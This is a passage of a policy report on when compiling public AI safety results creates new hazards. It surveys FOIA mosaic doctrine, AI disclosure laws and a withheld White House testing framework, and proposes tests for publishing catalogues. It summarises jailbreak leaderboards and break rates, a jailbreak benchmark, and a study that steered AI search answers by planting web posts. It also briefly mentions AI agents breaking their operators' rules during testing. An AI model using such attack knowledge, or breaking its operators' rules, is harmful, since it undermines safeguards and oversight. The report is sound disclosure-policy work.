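The government replies that outsiders are badly placed to judge. The Supreme Court agreed in CIA v. Sims (1985) that a detail that looks trivial to most people may be important to someone with a broader view. An agency that fully explained the danger might also have to reveal the facts it wants to keep secret. Both points are fair reasons for judges to trust the agency, but they give judges no way to find out when it is wrong.

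American courts have mostly accepted this position. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, courts recognise that any prediction of harm will be somewhat speculative, and ask whether the agency's judgement is reasonable, specific, plausible and in good faith. In 2017 one court let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal materials, because together they could reveal national-security information that no single printout made evident.

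Judges sometimes reject an agency's claim that releasing specific documents would cause harm. In a 2018 case that the Department of Justice also cites, a court reviewed the predicted harm from releasing various military records and found that some would cause harm and others would not. However, a judge still has little basis for evaluating a claim that depends on facts only the agency knows.

AI researchers could make claims that a compilation is dangerous easier to test. Someone who thinks two public datasets are dangerous together could ask an independent team to combine them and report, perhaps in confidence, what it learned. Officials who rely on the mosaic theory in court seldom face such a check.

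### What AI laws make developers publish

AI safety laws are increasing the number of public documents that people can compile. They mostly apply to companies that develop the largest models, and they let these companies remove sensitive details.

| Rules | What the companies publish | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
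| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework similar to California's | Broadly the same |
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

California's law has the most useful redaction rule. A company that redacts information must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the company removed it because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

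The European code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter creates a form of managed access in which the regulator is the trusted user. Companies that sign the chapter send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

None of the three addresses compilations by third parties. A university that gathers every published framework into one database has no duties under them, because it has not developed a large model. The rules also have each company decide what to redact from its own documents, but don't require it to check what those documents reveal when combined with its competitors'.

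Suppose two companies hire the same testing firm. One reports that an attack called "Test 14" broke its model but leaves out how the attack works. The other describes Test 14 in full because its own model resisted it. Each decision makes sense alone, but anyone who reads both reports learns how to attack the first company's model. A compiler who matched the reports by test name would give every reader that information, perhaps without noticing. Regulators and testing firms see reports from several companies, so they could look for such overlaps.

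From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises the serious safety incidents companies have told it about. The office must leave out anything that would endanger public safety or national security, so it will have to consider what the report reveals as a whole. But the report's sources are confidential, so it will disclose new information rather than compile what is already public.

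### Biological research

American policy on dangerous biological research is unsettled. A 2024 federal policy requires institutions that receive federal money for such research to review certain experiments with listed pathogens and toxins, and with viruses that could cause a pandemic. The policy encourages, but does not require, institutions to oversee the development of computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

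The policy focuses on experiments and what they might produce, so a team that only merged published measurements would not normally face its mandatory review. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels have a similar gap.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. In the meantime, he suspended federal funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. The deadline passed that September without a new policy. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how officials have thought about data than to what researchers can expect.

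### The White House testing framework

The US government has also reduced the AI test information it publishes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested advanced models and published reports on what they could do and how they compared. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing these assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order.

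That order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. By the beginning of August, officials had finished a framework for testing the models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents.

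Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework's benchmarks are classified, as are the thresholds that determine which models it covers. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The classified parts suggest a national-security motive, but the White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News. Much of the public case for secrecy came from a columnist at Semafor, who thought the framework's real use was to give the government early notice of new capabilities. Such notice could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. He also thought secrecy would not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety by secret methods.

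Critics had two main objections to keeping the White House's AI regulatory framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret* compares AI to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The advocacy group also argued that secrecy shut out Congress, independent experts and the public. In September, it and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations in asking the President to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the letter called sharing the terms of the review process a "fundamental responsibility" of government.

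The other objection was about competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had previewed the framework with selected technology companies but largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. The companies that saw the framework could prepare for it. The Obama administration's order forbids officials from classifying information to restrain competition, but that rule would not help a developer who wanted to see the unclassified part.

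The test results can also stay secret, because neither the government nor the companies have to release them or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

A freedom of information lawsuit has not produced the framework either. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

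FOIA's national-security exemption covers only information that officials have classified. The Department of Justice warns that being eligible for classification is not enough. If the framework was still unclassified, the administration would have needed another ground for withholding it. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but they must decide document by document, with a senior official taking part or directing the work.

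The administration has since made other promises about safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises a one-page agreement from 29 September in which six technology companies accepted internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for board committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Under this agreement, an auditor could find serious problems and the public might not learn of them unless the company or the government published the findings.

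CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had still not resumed publishing its research by early November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In August, Congress had begun asking why publication had stopped. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes public guidance that the centre helped write on handling AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing.

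The framework is a new government document, not a compilation of public ones, so the dispute over it doesn't show that officials consider compiling dangerous. But because of it, people who compile have lost an independent source of comparable results and can't check whether their own tables measure what the government considers important. Private trackers such as Gray Swan's may therefore become more valuable.

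### What a conference asks

Many AI datasets first appear in conference papers, so reviewers can look at a whole collection before it is published. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has authors state on a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse", such as scraped datasets. The guidelines suggest measures such as usage rules and restricted access. Authors can answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risk.

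*STRABLE* (2026) shows how this works for an ordinary compilation. Its researchers gathered 108 tables from 33 sources, covering eight fields including food, commerce and infrastructure, to test how well software learns from data that mixes words and numbers. They answered "N/A" to the safeguards question, explaining that the collection contained no generative models, images, private messages or scraped content with a high risk of misuse, and that they were redistributing content already available from the original sources.

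The answer is probably right for these tables. The compilers did little to the data beyond removing duplicates and columns that would spoil the test, and most of the subjects are mundane. Their description of the contents gives a reviewer some reason to think the collection is safe. Their point that the contents were already public does not, because the viral protein sequences that Maiwald and colleagues decided not to release were also public.

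The checklist has no question about what a collection makes possible that its sources did not. A careful reviewer might raise it anyway, but only if they knew the subject well enough to see a problem.

### Who reviews the whole collection

| Who reviews | When | Which compilations |
|---|---|---|
| US classification officials | Before release | Those the government owns, produces or controls |
| US agencies and courts, under FOIA | After someone requests a record | Government records only |
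| British prosecutors and courts, under section 58 | After someone has collected the material | Those that would give a terrorist practical help |
| Conference reviewers | Before publication | Those submitted with a paper, relying largely on the authors' answers |

Of the officials in the table, only US classification officials have an explicit rule for judging what a compilation reveals beyond its individual items, and they have no authority over a private group's catalogue of published AI results. AI regulators and export-control officials see some of the material that goes into such compilations but have no general duty to review what other people compile from it. A university ethics board is unlikely to do that review, since it mainly protects people who take part in research.

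A group that posts such a catalogue on its own website may therefore face no outside review, although its funder or the company hosting the file could set conditions. A British compiler would also have to consider section 58 if the catalogue included more than scores.

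## Criteria for deciding what to publish

A private group that compiles public AI results usually has to decide for itself what to release. American federal agencies, states and companies were in a similar position after September 2001. They held location data that somebody might misuse, and no central authority controlled it. *Making Decisions About 'Sensitive' Geospatial Data* (Domaratz, 2005) recalled that some organisations withdrew their data, some tried to remove the sensitive parts and others changed nothing.

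### The 2005 guidelines for map data

Domaratz, who worked for the US Geological Survey, co-chaired the group that drafted a common procedure, FGDC's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005). The FGDC is the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates map data across US agencies. Its procedure draws on RAND's finding that very little public map data would be of unique help to an attacker. An organisation that created a data set answers three questions in order:

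1. Would the data help someone choose a target, or plan or carry out an attack?
2. Is the sensitive information hard to observe and missing from open sources?
3. Do the security costs of releasing the data outweigh the benefits to society?

If any answer is no, the organisation is not justified in withholding the data. Domaratz gave the example of an aerial photograph of Washington that labelled an anti-aircraft missile battery. An attacker might find the label useful, but newspapers had already reported the battery and people could see it from the street. Removing the label would have protected nobody, so the organisation did not need to weigh the label's benefits.

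If all three answers are yes, the organisation considers changing the data before it considers restricting them. For example, a public map could show that a site stores a hazardous chemical without giving the amount. The FGDC raised this as a question but did not settle it, because a neighbour may care a lot whether the site holds 20 pounds or 50,000. The organisation then asks the same questions about the changed data, because a change can backfire. A blurred patch on a photograph, for example, may show people where to look.

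The procedure is harder to apply to a compilation. If every item is already in an open source, the answer to the second question seems to be no, and the compiler can publish. A member of Domaratz's audience objected that data are easier to find when more places offer them, and asked why anyone should help. He replied that the facts were already known and easy to find, so hiding them would give "a false sense of security". That is a good answer for a missile battery on a main street, but it is weaker for facts spread across two hundred papers because they are harder to find.

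The FGDC recognised that combining data sets presents "special challenges", and that the result may or may not be sensitive. Another questioner asked about a gas line and a telecoms line that cross without either owner knowing. Domaratz said the combined map would be a new data set and whoever made it would be responsible for it, though he doubted the crossing would be much use to an attacker. By the same reasoning, someone who merges public AI results can't rely on the decisions of the people who first published them.

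### Finding out who would use it

The answers to the FGDC's questions depend heavily on who the attacker is. When someone asked Domaratz to define an adversary, he said "people who would do you harm", which covers everyone from a teenager to a foreign army. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a more systematic way to judge how likely people are to misuse an AI system. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

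The framework is for AI systems but can be adapted to a catalogue. For example, a consumer magazine might want to rank voice-cloning tools but worry that fraudsters will read the ranking. At the plausibility stage, the magazine would check whether a fraudster could use the ranking to choose a convincing tool at all. At the performance stage, it would compare that tool with the one a fraudster would have found in a few minutes of searching. At the observed-use stage, it would look for signs that fraudsters consult such rankings.

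Goldstein and Sastry gave an example of why it isn't enough to show that a risk is plausible. In 2023, MIT students got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and policymakers took notice. But the students had not compared the chatbots with a search engine, and later studies that measured the difference had less clear results. Most arguments that compilations are dangerous still show only that the danger is plausible.

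The framework is most helpful for considering who might misuse the results. Goldstein and Sastry recommended recording what people used a system for, who they were and how often they did it, because experts often guess wrong. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption software would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, the people who misused it were criminals hiding their activities from the police. Someone compiling AI results who plans only for terrorists could make a similar mistake.

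Observed use is limited evidence because people hide misuse, and the cases investigators miss may differ from those they find. The framework also covers only misuses that somebody has thought to investigate.

### Six tests for a compilation

The tests below combine these two procedures with ideas from other sources. The selection and the noted changes to existing tests are original to this report.

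**What can a reader learn from the whole set that no single item reveals?** This test comes from the US order on classified information. One way to apply it is to write down the most sensitive claim that the set supports but no single item does, such as "Model X is the easiest of these fifty to break". Researchers often skip this step. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) accompanies a planned release of rankings of public test questions, and states that the rankings carry no misuse risk beyond that of the public data sets. This is probably true, because the rankings show how useful the questions are for testing, but the same statement would be wrong about a ranking of poorly guarded models.

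**Whose bottleneck does the set remove?** *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares an attacker's skills and resources to the rungs of a ladder. A state or a trained chemist already has many rungs, while a novice has few. New information matters most when it supplies the only rung an attacker lacks. The compiler should therefore name a type of attacker, the obstacle the set would remove for them, and the obstacles that would remain.

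**How easily could that person rebuild it?** This adapts the FGDC's yes-or-no question about uniqueness, because the effort of rebuilding a compilation is a matter of degree. A compiler could measure that effort by timing how long a colleague with no specialist knowledge takes to make a usable version with a current AI model.

**Does it contain results or usable material?** Shevlane and colleagues distinguished test results from test questions and from techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly treats testing for dangerous capabilities partly as an area of shared interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. *PACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, argues that its release is safe because it contains only evaluation tools and tables of overall scores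 on public benchmarks.

**Who benefits, and how much detail do they need?** The FGDC weighed benefits after deciding that data were sensitive. It makes sense to consider the level of detail at the same time, because readers need different amounts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of disclosure for outside testers. At one level, a tester learns what proportion of a model's training data could have harmful uses. At a higher level, the tester also learns how the developer chose and filtered the data.

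**Can the compiler undo the release?** This test is new. The FGDC expected organisations to review their decisions and sometimes tighten access later, but tightening access helps only if few people have kept copies. The test also asks whether the information will lose its value. A score for last year's model may soon be worthless to an attacker, while a working laboratory method may stay useful for decades.

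Under the FGDC's procedure, a single "no" answer ends the inquiry. The tests here need to be weighed together instead, because even a compilation that reveals nothing new may save someone search time. The case for restriction is strongest when a compilation contains usable material, removes the last obstacle for many people and would stay useful for years. It is weakest when a novice could gather all the compiled results in an afternoon.

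### Three worked cases

The table applies the tests to three compilations. The answers are judgements, since nobody has measured how much any of these compilations would help an attacker.

| Test | Misuse-safeguard scores by model | Hazardous test questions with answers | Named tools matched to steps of a harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the set adds | Which models are weakest | Checked answers in one place | Which tool suits which step |
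| Whose bottleneck | People who can defeat weak safeguards but not strong ones | Novices who can't tell good advice from bad | People with some training but no plan |
| Effort to rebuild | Low for a few models, high for fifty | High, because it takes experts | Moderate for a specialist, high for a novice |
| Results or usable material | Results | Usable material | Close to usable material |
| Who needs the detail | Buyers, regulators and developers need names and scores | Testers need the questions; most others need only scores | Each developer needs its own entry |
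| Can it be undone? | Partly, if developers fix the weaknesses | No | No |
| Likely decision | Publish | Managed access, with public scores | Withhold, and publish totals |

#### Safeguard scores by model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past their safeguards. For two of the models, finding one cost less than $300 each. FAR.AI found none for the other two and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

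FAR.AI thinks that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others, so the safety of all of them depends on the weakest. That is a reason to put pressure on the weakest developers, but attackers can also use the ranking to choose their targets. The benefit of publishing it seems larger than the risk, because FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use, and governments could refuse to buy models that fall short.

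Data from Gray Swan, which also publishes safeguard scores, give a rough estimate of how many messages a ranking saves an attacker. In its November 2026 competition, people attacked models without knowing which ones they were. About 2.8% of their messages got past a model's safeguards, so someone choosing models at random would need about 36 messages for one success. The rate for the weakest ranked model was 11.4%, or about nine messages per success, so knowing which model was weakest would save about 27 messages on average.

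That saves an attacker little effort, although fewer attempts also give a company fewer chances to notice and ban them. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. Some of the others may have barely tried, but lack of skill still seems to be a bigger obstacle than picking the wrong model.

Adding the prompts that defeated each model would change the decision, because the table would then contain material people could misuse. Adding scores for hazardous capabilities might also change it, especially for open-weight models. Leaving out the names would make the table safer but remove most of its value to buyers.

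#### Hazardous questions with answers

A novice could use a set of difficult questions about dangerous biology, with answers checked by experts, to correct mistakes they would otherwise miss. Such a set is also expensive to rebuild, as the cost of WMDP suggests. AI developers and independent testers need the full set, but a legislator who wants to know whether models are becoming more dangerous needs only the scores.

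*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents perform biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, acknowledges that publishing such tests can be an attention hazard, and it omits the prompt for one task, on evading screening. It also argues that the tested capabilities are already in the public literature and that the benefits of systematic testing outweigh the risks. Omitting the prompt is a more convincing precaution than appealing to the public literature.

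Deleting the answers to hazardous questions would help, because readers would have to find and check the answers themselves. It wouldn't always be enough, since a well-chosen question can reveal which problem an expert considers important. If the compiler replaced the hazardous questions with general ones that any biology student might study, the whole set could be public, but it would test dangerous knowledge less directly.

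#### Tools matched to steps

The third compilation would list the stages of a harmful project and name the software that helps most with each. Even if every tool were public and openly described by its makers, the matching would be new and would work as a plan. A specialist could probably produce much of it in a few weeks, so it would most help people with enough training to run the software but not enough to choose it.

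The table looks safer to publish than the test questions because it contains no instructions. But publishing it also has much smaller benefits, and private access for governments and developers, like that planned for RAND's observatory, would preserve most of them.

The level of detail matters most in this case. Without the tools' names, the table shows only how many tools help with each stage, much like the published version of RAND's index of biological tools. If the stages are removed instead, it becomes an ordinary software directory. Either version could usually be public, but the compiler would have to check that the two were not published together in a form that let readers match tools to stages.

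### Between release and secrecy

People who compile results can often keep most of the benefits without publishing everything they collect. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with attacks gathered from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They invented no new attacks, so their collection is largely a compilation of known ones. They still withheld the prompts, templates and code, partly to avoid spreading useful attack methods and partly to stop developers from training models to pass the test.

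The team did publish aggregate scores. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of ordinary test prompts and 18.65% of the same prompts after the team turned them into attacks. A regulator can learn from this that safeguards weaken under attack, while an attacker learns very little. But an average can hide a model with a serious problem, so it is a poor guide for someone choosing which model to buy.

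**Coarser bands** replace exact scores with categories such as weak, medium and strong. They work well when an attacker needs precise information, such as a building's exact location, but do much less for safeguard scores. Suppose the models in the weakest band have break rates between 4% and 12%, with an average of 8%. An attacker who picks among them at random needs about 12 messages for one success, compared with about eight against the weakest model. The bands would add only about four messages to the attack, and buyers would lose useful information.

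**Delaying until a fix exists** suits weaknesses that a company can repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that AI companies can usually fix a method of getting past safeguards once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has both experience with the problem and a stake in it. A compiler who waits should set a deadline in advance, so that a slow company can't keep its score out of the table indefinitely.

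Private test items let a compiler publish named scores while keeping the questions secret, but readers then can't check the questions. AILuminate, the safety benchmark that Maple and colleagues built on, partly solves this by splitting its prompts, more than 24,000 in each language, between a public practice set and a private official set. Outsiders can judge the quality of the practice set, but they have to trust that the official set is similar. For the most hazardous subjects, the practice questions might need to cover a harmless topic instead.

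Maple and colleagues also used **managed access**, sharing their evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. The FGDC suggested several levels of access, from anyone who identifies themselves, through emergency services, to the organisation's own staff. It also warned that giving data to selected organisations could let others demand the same data under freedom of information laws. A university should check whether this applies before it shares hazardous test questions with a public agency.

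#### A study of AI search

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used several of these options in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They studied whether people could influence the answers of AI search services by posting on websites that the services often cite. After they posted about a made-up concept, eight of the ten services cited the posts within seven days. They also paid a marketing company $14 to publicise a fictitious research topic, and one service cited the company's posts within an hour.

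Liu and colleagues acknowledged that bad actors could reuse their work, especially its findings about which websites to target. They reported the problem to all ten services before publishing, and six replied that they would consider the findings. The team will not release the templates it used to write the posts, or other tools that would make manipulation easier. It may release aggregate measurements after a review.

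They justified publishing the rest by arguing that companies already sell this kind of manipulation and that defenders need the measurements more than manipulators do. Their paper includes a table of 13 companies that offer to make clients more visible in AI answers, with prices for several. The table compiles public information and might help a manipulator choose a supplier. But the companies advertise, so anyone could rebuild it with a web search, and search services can use it to learn what kinds of manipulation they face.

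The public loses little if the templates are withheld, because other researchers can understand the problem without them. Withholding them won't stop a determined manipulator, since a competent writer could produce similar ones, but publishing them would give anyone a template that is ready to use once downloaded. Withholding them does make the experiment harder to repeat exactly, which controlled access for other researchers could remedy.

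### Catalogues that grow

A compiler who applies all six tests only when a catalogue opens can miss risks that later additions create. Suppose a university starts with a table of how often models refuse dangerous requests. The next year it adds scores for biological knowledge, and the year after that, a column showing which models people can download. Each addition is reasonable and comes from public sources, but by the third year any reader can filter the table for downloadable models that score high on biological knowledge and rarely refuse dangerous requests.

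A reviewer who checked only the new column would miss this, because knowing whether a model can be downloaded is harmless by itself. As with Data.gov, the number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the catalogue.

Gray Swan's tracker already combines several kinds of information. It labels closed-weight models, and its note on data rights mentions general capability scores from another organisation, Artificial Analysis. General scores are much less revealing than a ranking of biological skill would be, but the tracker shows how easily a useful catalogue can accumulate the kinds of data an attacker would want to combine.

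The FGDC recognised that decisions about sensitivity change over time, and planned to review its guidelines within five years. That is too slow for a catalogue that changes with every new model. It would be more practical to review the whole catalogue whenever the compiler adds a new type of column, includes a new kind of material such as prompts or transcripts, or makes it possible to link the catalogue to another data set. New rows of the same kind would need only an occasional check, unless they included a model unlike any already listed.

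Someone who did not propose the addition should review it, and should see the catalogue as a reader would, with its filters and download buttons. It is better to do this before the new column appears, since readers may keep copies.

### When somebody else publishes the same set

Domaratz showed his audience images of the same area from two organisations that had followed similar advice about what to hide but produced different results. He asked whether this did anything to reduce the danger. The FGDC's guidelines warn more bluntly that contradictory decisions can easily cancel each other out.

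The more groups hold the same information, the more likely it is that one of them will publish a hazardous compilation. If six groups could each publish one, and each independently has a 90% chance of deciding not to, the chance that all six hold back is only about 53%. The most careless or most optimistic group effectively decides for everyone. A careful compiler also loses credit and readers to whoever publishes first.

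The FGDC's remedy was for organisations with similar data to consult each other. AI researchers could do this privately before a release, since a public debate about a dangerous combination would draw attention to it. Funders could also set common conditions for the groups they support, and conferences that ask about safeguards, as NeurIPS does, could also ask what a collection adds to its sources. These measures would not bind someone who compiles results without needing funding and posts them on a personal website.

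Compilers should be careful about justifying publication on the grounds that someone else will publish the same material. This is often a guess, and the other version may be less complete or contain more errors. If another group has already published the same table, withholding a plain copy achieves almost nothing, but withholding corrections, rankings or links that the other version lacks may still be worthwhile.
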